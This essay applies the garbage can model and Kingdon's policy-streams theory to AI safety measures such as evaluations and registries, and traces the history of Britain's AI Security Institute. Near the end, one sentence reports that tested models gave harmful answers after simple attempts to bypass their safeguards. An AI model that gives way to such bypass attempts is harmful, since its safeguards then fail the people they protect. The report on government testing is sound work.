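# The garbage can model and AI safety policy: do evaluations and registries come before the problems they are meant to solve?

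## The garbage can model of how organizations decide

The garbage can model is a theory of how organizations make decisions, proposed by Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*. In the model, problems, solutions, people and occasions for deciding arise independently of one another, and a decision results when some of them happen to come together. An organization can therefore adopt a solution before anyone has said what it is for. Cohen, March and Olsen argued that the usual account, in which an organization notices a problem, looks for possible solutions, compares them and picks one, is often a poor description of what happens. The name comes from the paper's central image of an occasion for deciding as a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have on hand.

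Michael Cohen and James March worked at Stanford University, and Johan Olsen at the University of Bergen. They drew mainly on seven studies of universities, three of them their own, but the theory soon spread beyond education. Glynn, Greve and Rao, in *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making*, put the paper's citations at more than 10,000 and trace its influence into political science, where John Kingdon used it to explain how subjects get onto the agenda of the US Congress. The theory is also a natural one to apply to artificial intelligence (AI) policy, because governments and AI companies have adopted many measures in a short time, including tests of new models and public lists of AI systems. For each measure, one can ask whether anyone had defined the problem before the measure arrived.

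### Three conditions and four streams

The theory applies to what Cohen and colleagues call organized anarchies. These are organizations, or sometimes just situations, that meet three conditions.

In the garbage can model, problematic preferences are goals that are vague or contradict each other. A university wants good teaching, famous research, contented staff and a balanced budget, but nobody has worked out how much of one it would give up for more of another. People in such an organization often find out what they want by doing something and seeing how they like it.

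An organization has unclear technology when its members don't really know why their methods work. "Technology" here means the organization's way of getting results, not its machines. The members carry on by trial and error and by habits left over from past accidents.

Fluid participation means that the people involved and the effort they give change from one decision to the next. A dean who fights for weeks over one appointment may skip the meeting about another.

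Cohen, March and Olsen thought that every organization is like this some, but not all, of the time, and that the conditions are easiest to see in public, educational and illegitimate organizations. For such settings they proposed following four streams, each with its own causes and pace.

Problems are whatever concerns people inside or outside the organization. The paper's examples range from family and pay to whichever crisis of mankind is in the news. Solutions make up a separate stream, because a solution is somebody's product and exists whether or not anyone needs it yet. On the usual account, a company has trouble with its payroll, searches for help and discovers computers. Cohen and colleagues thought the process also runs the other way, with the computer already there as "an answer actively looking for a question". They attributed this to more than salesmanship, writing that people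 in organizations often cannot tell what the question is until they know the answer.

Levine's *In Defense of Institutions as "Garbage Cans"* gives a more everyday example, an imagined professor who keeps proposing a new post in a particular field. Over the years, the professor presents the post as the answer to one problem after another, including needs that students say they have.

The remaining streams are participants and choice opportunities. Participants come and go, and their attendance at a meeting depends on what else they have to do as well as on the matter being decided. A choice opportunity is an occasion when people expect the organization to decide something, such as when a contract needs a signature, a post falls vacant or a budget year ends. Many of these occasions recur on a schedule, whether or not anybody has a problem to bring. "A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice"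 acknowledges that the four streams influence one another to some degree, but treats them as independent to examine the effects of their timing.

When the streams meet, the organization can reach its decision in one of three ways. In a decision by resolution, people work on the problems until they have solved them, which is how most of us assume decisions are made. In a decision by oversight, which here means overlooking rather than supervising, people decide before any problem becomes attached to the choice. In a decision by flight, problems block a choice until a more attractive choice opens elsewhere and they move to it. People can then decide, but the decision solves nothing. For example, a quarrel over status might stall a faculty meeting about a new building. Once the quarrel moves to the budget meeting, the faculty approves the building.

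### The simulation

"A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" uses a computer simulation to find out how often each kind of decision would occur. The Fortran program is printed at the end of the paper. Each run lasts 20 periods. Ten choice opportunities, or choices for short, open one per period over the first 10 periods, and 20 problems appear two per period over the same time. Ten participants are present from the start.

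Participants have energy, which represents the time and effort they can give. The ten participants together have 5.5 units a period, or 0.55 each if all have the same amount. The program multiplies this energy by a solution coefficient, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how good the available solutions are. With the coefficient set at 0.6, the participants supply 5.5 × 0.6 = 3.3 units of effective energy a period, and 66 units over the whole run.

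The simulation reduces the stream of solutions to a constant coefficient. Fioretti and Lomi (2008), who rebuilt the model with newer software in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, note that this amounts to a single solution that everyone uses for every decision. The simulation can therefore produce decisions that solve no problem, but not a solution that exists before the problem it is later attached to, because it doesn't represent solutions as separate objects. Support for that idea, the one most people remember, comes from the university studies and the theory's prose argument.

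Solving problems takes energy, and the simulation uses three load levels. Each of the 20 problems needs 1.1 units of energy under a light load, 2.2 under a moderate load and 3.3 under a heavy load, for totals of 22, 44 and 66. The organization has 66 units available, so in principle it could solve every problem in every run.

In the model, a choice needs as much energy as all the problems attached to it need together, and the organization makes the choice as soon as the energy spent on it reaches that total. Each participant works on one choice per period, the one closest to being made, which is the one with the smallest gap between the energy it needs and the energy already spent on it. Each problem also attaches to one choice at a time and moves to whichever is closest to being made.

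Problems in the model move about by themselves, which sounds odd. It probably helps to picture people with a grievance who raise it wherever a decision looks close, and the paper refers in one place to "problem carriers". When a problem leaves a decision, the decision no longer needs the energy that problem required, but the energy a participant has already spent on it remains after the participant leaves. This difference is easy to see in a later reconstruction of the program, Modeling Commons' *Garbage can model NL 6.04*.

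The last ingredient is structure, which determines which problems and participants can go to which choices. Under open access ("unsegmented" in the paper), any problem can attach to any choice. Under hierarchical access, important problems can reach many choices, while important choices admit only important problems. Under specialized access, each problem can go to only one choice, and each choice admits only two problems. The same three patterns apply to participants, and there are three ways of dividing energy between important and unimportant people. Three loads, three patterns for problems, three for participants and three divisions of energy make 81 kinds of organization. Running each kind with two orders of arrival for choices and two for problems gives 324 runs.

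### One choice worked by hand

Suppose the load is moderate and any participant or problem can go to any choice. In the first period, one choice opens and two problems appear and attach to it. All ten participants work on that choice. It requires 4.4 units of energy, 2.2 for each problem, but the participants supply only 3.3. They are 1.1 units short, so they can't make a decision yet.

In the second period another choice opens. If both problems leave for it, the first choice no longer requires any energy. The 3.3 units already spent there are then more than enough, and the organization makes the first choice by flight.

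Whether they would leave depends on what each problem and each participant compares, which the Fortran specifies more precisely than the prose. In every period the program opens the new choices and problems, moves the problems, moves the participants, and then adds up what each choice needs and has. Problems and participants therefore both move based on the gaps from the end of the previous period, as the paper's text also states. Neither the participants nor the other problems respond to where a problem moves in the current period.

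The text also leaves out that the program starts each new choice 1.1 units short, as if a small problem were already there. Every comparison accounts for the effect of the move itself, adding a problem's need to the gap at the new choice or subtracting a participant's contribution from it.

For our two problems, the gap is 1.1 if they stay and 1.1 + 2.2 = 3.3 if they move, so they stay. For each participant, the gap is also 1.1 if they stay but 1.1 − 0.33 = 0.77 if they move, so all ten move. Let's assume, to keep the arithmetic short, that no further problems arrive. The new choice then has no problems attached, and the organization makes it at once, by oversight, wasting 3.3 units of energy. The old choice is still 1.1 short. If a third choice opens in the next period, the participants are attached to neither open choice, so each subtracts 0.33 from both gaps, and both come to 0.77. The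 program settles such a tie in favor of the lower-numbered choice. If that is the third choice, the participants make another decision that solves nothing. If it is the old choice, or if no third choice opens, they go back to the old choice, supply another 3.3 units and solve both problems.

The result is different when the first choice has four problems, which together need 8.8 units. The participants have spent 3.3, leaving a gap of 5.5. A problem that moves to the new choice faces a gap of only 2.2 + 1.1 = 3.3, so it moves. All four problems make the same comparison from the same earlier figures, so they all move, and so do the ten participants. The first choice now needs nothing and has already received 3.3 units, so the organization makes it by flight, with no problems or participants attached. The second choice ends the period with four problems, ten participants and a gap of 5.5, just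 as the first choice had. If another choice opens, all the problems and participants move again.

Critics later made this crowding a main target. Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, reran the program and objected that its agents move in lockstep. Cohen and colleagues had considered the crowding one of their findings. They wrote that participants in such an organization would feel that they were always working on the same problems in slightly different settings, mostly without results.

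### What the runs showed

On average over the 324 runs, the organization left 1.0 of its 10 choices unmade and 12.3 of its 20 problems unsolved. The paper's main result is that an organization can make nearly all of its choices and still leave most of its problems unsolved.

In Cohen and colleagues' figures, only 40% of choices solved any problem, and the organization made the rest by flight or oversight. The share that solved a problem varied a good deal with the load and with the problems' access to choices.

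| Share of choices that solved problems | Open access | Hierarchical access | Specialized access | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light load | 38% | 61% | 65% | 55% |
| Moderate load | 4% | 27% | 60% | 30% |
| Heavy load | 35% | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| All loads | 26% | 37% | 58% | 40% |

Resolution is most common under specialized access, because a problem that can attach to only one choice cannot leave it for another. However, problems then wait longer for a choice that is open to them, and in most cases decisions also take longer. No structure in any run kept both conflict and waiting low by solving problems quickly.

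Under a light load, the organization has 66 units of energy, three times the 22 its problems need, yet 45% of its choices still solve nothing. So a shortage of effort can't be the whole explanation. Much of the effort is at the wrong choice when it is needed. "A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" also says that flight and oversight generally increase with load, which is true from light (45%) to moderate (70%) but not from moderate to heavy (64%). The 4% for open access under a moderate load is also strange, with 38% and 35% on either side of it. It suggests that some results depend on how the particular sums work out, much as they did in the example with two problems and four.

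In the most quoted finding, from the runs with a hierarchy of problems or of participants, the organization used flight or oversight to make 86% of the important choices that opened early and 65% of those that opened late. For unimportant choices, the shares were 54% for those that opened early and 60% for those that opened late. Cohen and colleagues connect this with the common observation that big decisions in large organizations often seem to just happen.

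I would not rely too heavily on the 86% figure because of the model's access rules. Under hierarchical access, only two of the 20 problems can ever reach the most important choice, while all 20 can reach the least important. When an important choice opens early, often neither of its two problems exists yet, so the organization makes the choice by oversight. At least in those runs, some of the effect follows from how the model defines the hierarchy. The simulation can't show whether real hierarchies shield their top decisions from most problems in the same way.

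The results for problems differed from those for choices. Under hierarchical access, the organization solved unimportant problems about as often as important ones, but only if they appeared early. It solved 46% of the important problems that appeared early and 44% of those that appeared late, compared with 48% of early unimportant problems and 25% of late ones.

"A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" ends by applying the model to American colleges in hard times. The simulation used guesses about how a loss of resources would change the load and the structure at four kinds of college. At a large, rich university, the simulated share of choices that solve problems fell from 68% to 21%, then recovered to 65%. The paper remarks that, if this result was right, magazines in the next decade would carry articles crediting a new president with bringing such a university peace and progress.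 The exercise rests on many assumptions, as the paper acknowledges, and tests nothing by itself. It does illustrate one kind of claim the model can support, that a change in load or access will change how an organization decides even if its members are no wiser or more foolish than before.

### What the model claims

Cohen and colleagues say that a theory of organized anarchy will describe part of what almost any organization does, but never all of it. They accept that content, relevance and competence have some control over which problems, people and choices come together, but argue that timing and the overall load also have a strong influence. A single decision in which the solution came first would therefore not show that the model describes everything an organization does, nor would one in which people solved a known problem refute the model.

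The model does not treat decisions as random, although people often describe it that way. Ando and Tsurusaki (2025), for example, extend the model and summarize it as a "random convergence" of participants, problems, solutions and choice opportunities. In the 1972 program, the only random element is the order in which choices and problems arrive, and Cohen, March and Olsen drew those orders once and then kept them. Everything after that follows from the rules, so the same inputs always give the same outputs. In a 2012 restatement quoted by Glynn and colleagues, the three describe their view of events as "temporal" rather than intentional or consequential. To explain a decision, a follower of the model will look at who was in the room and what else was going on that month, and these things have causes of their own.

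In *Garbage Can in the Lab*, Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012) ran an experiment that helps show the difference between timing and randomness, with people in place of the simulated participants. They recruited 64 people in Odense and Venice and divided them into 16 groups of four. Each group played a smaller version of the model ten times, with 8 choices, 16 problems and 10 periods. Everyone received 7 euros and a chance of winning 14 more, and that chance rose with the number of problems the group solved, so nobody had a reason to work against the others.

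The groups made 62% of their choices by flight or oversight, compared with 60% for the computer model with the same settings. The groups solved an average of 2.98 of the 16 problems, compared with 2.64 for the model, and they did not improve with practice. Individuals varied more than they do in the program. They went to the choice nearest to decision 57% of the time and to the one furthest from it 34% of the time.

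Then Knudsen and colleagues reran the computer version with participants who moved at random. These simulated participants solved 6.04 problems, more than twice as many as those who followed the original rule, and the share of choices made by flight or oversight fell to 42%. So the garbage can's poor results come from everyone going where a decision is close, a habit that looks sensible, and not from randomness. The experiment covers only half of the model, since the software moved the problems and people controlled only their own effort. It also provides little evidence about organizations whose members want different things, which is where the theory started. Still, it's decent evidence that real people, with money at stake and a shared goal, behave enough like the simulated ones to produce the same pattern.

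The model is also misread as a complaint about bad management. Cohen and colleagues agree that the process solves problems poorly, but they point out that it lets an organization keep making choices, and occasionally solve problems, when its goals are in dispute and its members are occupied with other matters. They consider it wrong to judge the process against a textbook model of rational choice, because it occurs where the conditions for that model are missing. In some settings, such as pure research and family life, they would not even want to remove the conditions that give rise to it.

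### The four streams in AI policy

In AI policy, the stream of problems consists of harms that people fear or have already suffered, such as fake sexual images of real people or an AI model helping someone build a weapon. The solutions are policy measures such as evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and registries, which are official lists where developers enter their systems or models. They also include compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which legal duties apply, and safety frameworks, in which a company publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The participants are ministers, officials, company staff and researchers, who come and go with elections, jobs and funding. The choice opportunities are summits, bills and budgets. A summit's date and guest list can be set well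 before anyone knows what it will decide.

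## Objections to the model and how to test it on AI policy

Critics have objected to the garbage can model partly because it is hard to prove wrong. If timing decides which problems, solutions and people come together, nearly every decision will fit the theory once its outcome is known. In 2001, the political scientists Bendor and colleagues argued that the model's verbal theory does not give researchers an adequate foundation to build on. They also argued that the computer simulation is incompatible with the verbal theory, so the results of one can't support the other.

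They object that problems and participants in the simulation move from choice to choice as a crowd. In the verbal theory, one difficult problem may leave a choice while easier ones stay behind, and the people there may then solve those. In the program, as Fioretti and Lomi explain in their account of the dispute, all the problems leave together, so a flight always leaves behind a choice with no problems attached. This objection is weaker under specialized access, which keeps the problems from crowding together.

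Bendor and colleagues thought many of these faults had grown worse in later work, including March and Olsen's "new institutionalism", which explains politics largely through the rules and routines of institutions. They called for a fundamental overhaul.

In *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics* (2001), Johan Olsen rejected the proposed rescue as alien to the spirit of the original work. He accused the critics of "unproductive tribal warfare" and of a narrow idea of good political science. According to Fioretti and Lomi, Olsen replied that the lockstep was deliberate and conveyed the idea that people in such organizations keep meeting the same problems and never solve them.

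On that reply, if Cohen, March and Olsen built the crowding into the program, its appearance in the output is no evidence that crowding happens in organizations. The laboratory experiment by Knudsen, Warglien and Yi is better evidence, because its volunteers were free to go elsewhere and still did about as badly as the program.

### What a rebuilt simulation reproduced

Fioretti and Lomi accepted the criticism of the program but wanted to know whether the theory's conclusions would hold without the lockstep. In their version, participants, choice opportunities, solutions and problems are four separate kinds of object that move at random over a grid. If a participant, an opportunity and a solution land on the same square and no problem is there, the result is a decision by oversight. If a problem is there too, the participants solve it if their combined ability multiplied by the solution's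 efficiency is greater than the problem's difficulty. In the standard runs, each participant's ability and each solution's efficiency are 1 and each problem's difficulty is 1.5, so one participant will fail and two will succeed. When the participants are not able enough to solve the problem, everyone on the square is stuck until an opportunity carries the problem away, which is a flight.

Fioretti and Lomi's version of the model confirmed five of the eight conclusions they draw from the 1972 paper. Most decisions still solved no problem, harder problems made the organization less efficient, and many problems went unsolved for a long time. Important choices were the least likely to solve anything. Participants also kept meeting the same problems, although the new program doesn't force them to. In one set of runs, about 63% of participants' encounters with problems were repeats, compared with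 13% of their encounters with choice opportunities and 16% of those with solutions.

The other three conclusions failed. They concerned which choices go unmade, whether organizations solve important problems first, and how hierarchy and specialization combine. More importantly for practical advice, restricting which problems could reach which choices reduced the number of unsolved problems in the 1972 runs but generally increased it, often sharply, in the rebuilt version. The model is therefore a poor guide to how a government should organize its AI policy.

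Even the five confirmations are weaker evidence than they look. Fioretti and Lomi explain that oversight is so common in their version because three objects are more likely to land on one square than four. That is true of anything that moves at random, so it reveals little about organizations in particular. The result for important choices has a similarly simple cause, since every problem and participant can reach the unimportant ones. When Knudsen, Warglien and Yi made participants move at random in the original program, the opposite happened, and most choices did solve problems. The results probably differ because problems move toward a choice in the original program, but may miss it on the grid. Most decisions solve nothing in both models, but for different reasons.

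Two of the critics, Bendor and Shotts, later built three versions of their own that include chance and yield testable predictions (*Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory*, 2012). Their outcomes depend on how far people's preferences conflict, where people direct their attention and how often they make mistakes. In one model, timing produced patterns, but only when people's preferences also supplied some order.

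This last result points to the most obvious gap in the 1972 model, which is that its participants want nothing in particular. Fioretti and Lomi acknowledge that people in the model, including their own version of it, have no memory, form no expectations and seem uninterested in what they decide. That assumption might be reasonable for a professor at a dull committee meeting, but it is harder to accept for a minister who has staked a reputation on an AI summit or a company whose next product is under discussion.

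### Advocates and policy windows

The most influential successor to the garbage can model is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, first published in 1984. It adapts the model to the US federal government and restores the role of people acting with a purpose. According to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, Kingdon's evidence came from interviews with more than 240 people involved in making policy, mostly on health and transport.

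Kingdon kept the idea of separate streams but reduced their number from four to three. Problems and solutions each have a stream, and the solutions stream is called the "policy" stream. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), Kingdon merged participants and choice opportunities into a "politics" stream because he was studying the content of policy rather than the internal workings of organizations. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups.

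Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, explain that policymakers' attention shifts abruptly from one problem to another, while a workable solution takes years to prepare, as specialists propose it, amend it and get used to it. Anyone who starts designing a solution when the crisis arrives will be too late. Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs", the advocates who invest their time in a proposal, therefore prepare it in advance and wait for a policy window, a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and favorable politics can be joined. They can't open windows at will, so Kingdon compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave.

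In *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media*, Melnyk, Dolny and colleagues (2026) retell one of Kingdon's examples, about health maintenance organizations, a form of private health insurance. In the early 1970s, officials were worried about the federal health programs but had no solution that seemed to fit. Then the head of a policy group who favored competing private insurers happened to sit next to a senior member of the Nixon administration on a plane. Within weeks the idea was on its way to becoming policy.

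Melnyk and colleagues call this a classic garbage can process, and the seating was certainly luck. But the passenger had the proposal ready and knew how to make use of a captive listener, so the story is just as good an example of deliberate advocacy. A single anecdote, however well documented, can't show whether luck or advocacy produced the result.

Kingdon's theory is also very easy to use, which is partly a weakness. Cairney and Jones remark that a researcher can read one book, or a couple of its chapters, and produce a publishable case study. They examined 41 applications, nearly all from a list that a leading expert on the theory had picked to show it at its best, and found few that engaged seriously with other theories of policymaking. An earlier review of 311 applications had concluded that most used Kingdon only superficially. Anyone can find a problem, a solution and some politics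 in the history of an AI law, but it is harder to find something that would have looked different if the theory were wrong.

### Why solutions chase problems

Kingdon observed that people often promote a solution before they draw attention to the problem they will attach it to, but he did not fully explain why. Béland and Howlett (2016), in *How Solutions Chase Problems*, take their explanation from research on emissions trading, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute. Voss and Simons (2014), in *Instrument Constituencies and the Supply Side of Policy Innovation*, had noticed that a group of people, which they called an instrument constituency, formed around this policy instrument and kept it going. Its members may include academics, consultants, officials and businesspeople, and they need not agree about what the instrument is for.

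Voss and Simons distinguish two kinds of promise that hold such a group together. Functional promises are about results for the public, such as cleaner air. Structural promises are about what members can expect to gain if governments adopt the instrument, such as new posts, contracts, research fields or agencies. None of this requires cynicism, because a person who has spent ten years learning to design permit markets will sincerely see many problems that a permit market could solve.

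Pension privatization is the clearer of Béland and Howlett's two cases from social policy. It replaces public pensions that guarantee a set benefit with personal savings accounts that don't. Economists were already debating the idea in the 1970s, and Chile's military government adopted it in the early 1980s. The World Bank backed it in 1994, and José Piñera, a former Chilean minister, promoted it in countries as different as Kazakhstan and the United States. Its supporters attached it to worries about aging populations and the cost of existing schemes, and they kept promoting it after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments had largely lost interest. The International Labour Organization, part of the rival constituency for social insurance, opposed them.

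The two cases show that such groups exist, which is all that Béland and Howlett meant them to show. They don't establish that the groups caused governments to act. The groups are also hard to distinguish from other actors. Béland and Howlett divide the work among experts who define problems, constituencies that promote instruments, and coalitions of politicians and parties that fight over adoption. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, similarly match one group to each of Kingdon's three streams. Yet Béland and Howlett call the American experts and officials who built up old-age insurance an instrument constituency in some places and a community of problem experts in another. The same people seem to have done both jobs.

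In *Participation in Policy Streams*, Robinson and Eller (2010) tested whether the problem and policy streams have separate participants by surveying school superintendents, the officials who run school districts, about efforts to prevent violence in schools. Nowlin (2011) explains in *Theories of the Policy Process* that if the streams are separate, taking part in one should limit a person's part in the other. But Robinson and Eller found that many individuals and organizations helped both to identify problems and to propose policies.

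This counts against any theory that gives each stream its own people. It is weaker evidence against the 1972 model, in which participants are a separate stream and may bring any problem or solution. A superintendent could have wanted more school counselors for years, for reasons unrelated to violence, and then proposed them after a stabbing. The survey would count that person in both streams, even though the solution came first. School districts are also small, so one official may have to handle both problems and solutions.

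Following a single solution over time is more informative. Nowlin describes a 2009 study by Boscarino that did this with two American environmental groups, the Wilderness Society and the Sierra Club. Both promoted sustainable forestry as the answer to different problems as the economy, climate change or water quality became prominent. Boscarino called this "problem surfing".

### What researchers have done on AI policy

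Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, has made the fullest application of Kingdon's framework to AI. For *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), he coded 63 AI strategy documents that the US government published or collected between 2016 and 2020, recording the problems, solutions, events and statistics in each. He wanted to find out whether ethical and social concerns had changed the usual agenda of technology policy, which is about growth, security and skilled workers.

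Officials mentioned ethics to a degree that Schiff thinks may be unprecedented for a new technology. But the events and figures they cited were overwhelmingly economic and geopolitical, and their broad ethical statements often led to no specific proposal. Calls for public participation were widespread, but the concrete recommendations mostly named experts from industry or government.

Schiff's tentative explanation for one of these gaps resembles the garbage can model. Privacy received more concrete proposals than inequality, perhaps because officials believed that technical fixes for privacy were available. If so, the supply of solutions helped determine which problems got serious attention. Schiff also found officials recommending trustworthy AI partly because it would encourage consumers to adopt the technology, so one measure served both ethical and commercial purposes.

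The study has two limitations here. Its documents end in 2020, before governments set up bodies to test the most capable models. A finished strategy paper also tends to present a problem and then its solution, whatever order people thought of them in.

Filgueiras (2025), writing more recently in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, cites both the 1972 paper and Béland and Howlett, but studies how governments' use of AI changes the knowledge on which they base policy. Neither Schiff nor Filgueiras tests the garbage can model on AI safety measures. Using the model to explain the history of evaluations or registries is therefore an interpretation, and it needs to be compared with other explanations that might fit better.

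### Four questions and four explanations

At least three other explanations could account for a measure that seems to have arrived before its problem. The first is deliberate advocacy of the kind Kingdon, Béland and Howlett describe, in which people who already wanted the measure found a problem to attach it to and an occasion to propose it. The second is that frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, may have used their power to obtain the measures that suited them. The third is learning by doing, in which officials adopt a measure because they don't yet understand the problem and expect the measure to produce evidence about it.

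Learning by doing overlaps with the garbage can model more than the others do, because Cohen, March and Olsen also thought that people find out what they want by acting. It differs from the model in that people set out to learn.

Four questions can help separate these explanations. Which came first, the measure or the problem? Did anyone define the problem in a document that states the harm, how AI would cause it, and the level at which action must follow? Did the measure survive when its stated purpose changed? Did the same people take part throughout? The expectations below are inferences from the theories, and a supporter of any one theory might word them differently.

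| | Garbage can | Deliberate advocacy | Company power | Learning by doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | Either order; an occasion already on the calendar prompts adoption | Measure first; promoters look for a problem and an occasion | Measure first, often as something companies already do | Measure first, with a stated question for it to answer |
| Definition of the problem | Missing, or several that conflict | Present, in terms that suit the measure | Loose, or worded so that companies judge when to act | Vague at first, more exact as results come in |
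| Survival after a change of purpose | Likely if another problem is at hand; otherwise the measure may lapse | Likely, because the same promoters supply the new purpose | Likely if the measure suits companies | Likely only if officials revise the measure in light of results |
| Participants | Different people, or the same people with different effort | A lasting core of promoters | The same companies, which tend to win disputes | Staff or records that carry lessons forward |

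Most of the obvious evidence fits more than one explanation. To deal with this, Piross (2024), in *Instrument constituencies in the policy process*, asks how likely a researcher would be to find a given piece of evidence if the favored explanation were false. If, to use invented numbers, a measure comes before its problem in 80% of both deliberate advocacy cases and garbage can cases, finding that order doesn't help choose between them. If a promoter offers one measure for two unrelated problems in 60% of advocacy cases but only 20% of garbage can cases, finding that would turn even odds into odds of three to one for advocacy. Nobody knows the real percentages for AI policy, but the reasoning works without them.

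By this standard, order of arrival is weak evidence on its own, since a measure that came first fits all four explanations. It does count against the ordinary account, in which people notice a problem and then design a solution. But as Piross points out, disproving that account doesn't show which of its competitors is right. The reason for the decision is better evidence. If officials adopted a measure because a summit was six weeks away and they needed something to announce, that favors the garbage can model. If the measure's promoters had lobbied for the summit, that favors advocacy.

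Dating a problem is also tricky because the lack of a solution can be presented as the problem. Melnyk and colleagues had two experts sort some 4,000 tweets by US senators into problems, solutions and other matters, and the experts agreed on about 90% of them, so the distinction seems workable. But one example in their category of problems is the statement that funding for SNAP, the federal food aid program, needs to increase, which is a solution. Similarly, people say that nobody independently tests new AI models. That may be true and important, but it describes a missing evaluation without saying what harm the evaluation would prevent. The definition of the problem therefore needs all three parts, and the problem should be dated from when somebody first supplied them.

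A missing definition doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, at least at the start. Officials may have been confused, rushed, content to let companies fill in the details, or waiting for data, and the published text could be identical in each case. A government may also have defined the danger in a classified paper. Later decisions are better evidence. The learning explanation becomes more plausible if several years of testing lead officials to state the harm more exactly and name a level at which they will act, and less plausible if results accumulate while the definition stays as vague as before.

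The 1972 simulation does not test whether measures outlive their purpose, because it does nothing more with a choice once someone has made it. The table's expectation about survival comes from the verbal theory, in which, as Fioretti and Lomi put it, solutions do not age. Piross's review of 17 case studies of instrument constituencies gives several examples of measures that outlived their purpose. Mexico's payments to landowners for protecting ecosystems began as an environmental program and later became a way of reducing poverty. Germany's support for regional clusters of firms and researchers began as help for local economies and later served internationally competitive research.

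Piross considers this detachment from any particular problem one of the two most distinctive signs of an instrument constituency, along with activity across many stages and areas of policy. However, a new label on an old program may only mean that a new government wanted one. The best evidence for a constituency would be a participant who admits changing the argument to save the measure. It would count against the constituency explanation if circumstances changed over a long period and nobody tried to find the measure a new purpose. The 17 studies probably make such constituencies look easier to find than they are, because Piross left out a study of Italian administrative reform that found no sign of one and so provided little information about how they behave.

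A stable set of participants is a problem for the garbage can model, which assumes that people and their attention come and go. But it fits the other three explanations about equally well. A company can attend every meeting without getting its way, and a government might invite the same companies each time because only they have access to the models. Testing for company power requires a dispute, such as a measure that governments dropped after companies opposed it, or one that governments passed over companies' objections.

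Advocacy and company power are especially hard to tell apart because they can involve the same person. An employee who has spent years developing evaluations at a frontier developer belongs to the company and perhaps also to an instrument constituency. Both explanations predict the same behavior as long as evaluations are good for the company. But if an evaluation threatened to delay a profitable model, a committed promoter of evaluations would still want the evaluation to go ahead, while a company guarding its revenue would look for a way around it.

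## Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing of new models

Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organization inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test new AI models, often before release, to find out what the models can do and how people might misuse them. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of the British Parliament, calls it the first state-sponsored organization in the world to focus on advanced AI safety. It has kept testing models for three years under three prime ministers, though ministers have several times changed the reasons they give for its existence.

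### From a taskforce to an institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ministers based it on the group that had procured Britain's covid vaccines. They wanted it to keep the country competitive as well as to promote the "safe and reliable use" of these models across the economy.

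In June Sunak announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety later that year, and the technology investor Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair. By September the taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce and was hiring researchers to assess the dangers of the most capable models. The institute replaced it in November and took over the safety research. The work on public services and national capability stayed with the department.

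Sunak announced the institute in a speech on October 26, six days before the summit opened at Bletchley Park. He argued that AI companies should not mark their own homework, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". He gave this learning explanation before the institute had any results to justify.

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. A smaller group of governments and companies agreed to cooperate on testing. The British government used the occasion to launch the institute, with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Ministers promised it would explore every risk, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

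That is a very long list, and minimizing "surprise" is an unusual goal. An institute can make a government less surprised even if nobody decides what to do about its findings. Officials also wrote at the time that the institute would not declare any model safe or be responsible for release decisions.

The government had outlined the first two of the three parts of a defined problem. In a discussion paper before the summit, officials described harms such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and how a capable model might contribute to them. They did not specify a test result that should stop a release.

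Testing was probably available so early because it required little agreement. Developers already tested their own models, and OpenAI had let an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. A government that wanted to do the same needed staff, computers and the companies' permission, but no new law. To set a limit, it would have had to decide how much extra help a model may give someone building a weapon, then impose that decision on companies that might object. Experts could not have settled that question because, as Rough notes, they still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. People on both sides of such a dispute can support testing because each side expects the results to prove it right.

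The summit gave ministers a deadline and something to announce, which fits the garbage can model. But Sunak's government had itself called the summit, and its taskforce was already recruiting testers, so the timing also fits deliberate advocacy.

### A new name and a change of subject

The next three summits moved away from the subject of the first. In Seoul, in May 2024, the hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. Companies made safety commitments, and ministers from more than two dozen countries promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, in France. The thresholds were an attempt to supply the missing third part of the definition.

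France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and devoted much of it to jobs, the environment and AI in the public interest. The summit's declaration contains no risk thresholds. Britain and the United States refused to sign it, and the British government complained that it did not deal adequately with national security. India organized the agenda of the AI Impact Summit, held in Delhi in February 2026, around people, planet and progress.

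This comes close to the model's account of how organizations leave problems unsolved. Ministers left a difficult question for a coming summit, the new hosts gave that summit another subject, and the delegates agreed on a declaration without answering the question. It is not flight in the strict sense, because the thresholds did not move to a more attractive decision, at least not one that governments were making. The outcome also has a simple political explanation, because each host chooses the agenda, and France and India had different interests from Britain.

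The institute tested models regardless of the summits' subject. In the week of the Seoul summit, it published results for five models, all of which gave harmful answers after simple attempts to bypass their safeguards. It later tested new models jointly with its American counterpart.

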